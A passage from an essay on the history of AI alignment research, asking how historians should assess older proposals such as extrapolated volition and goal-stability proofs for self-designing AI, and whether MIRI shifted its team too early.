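The better reason to return to this work is its underlying question of how an AI that helps design its successor can pass on the right goal. Yudkowsky asked it because he expected programs to rewrite themselves, and it matters again now that language models do some of the research for the next models. Gordin could fairly say that present concerns led us to this question, just as they led us to tool AI. But nobody has answered it yet, so a historian can't judge the old attempts by how closely they match a modern answer, as Chang can when he credits phlogiston with anticipating electrons.

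None of this shows that MIRI moved half its team too soon. The other half stayed, and nobody has described how to use those proofs to make a safer version of any system that companies have built since.

Historians could depend less on current systems if they first collected the proposals of the 2000s and 2010s and recorded why people stopped working on each one, and only then asked which resemble today's AI. They would keep a proposal if people had set it aside because they lacked the means to carry it out, as with extrapolated volition, or because they expected a different kind of machine, as with the proofs about goals. They could drop a proposal if somebody had shown that it would not work.
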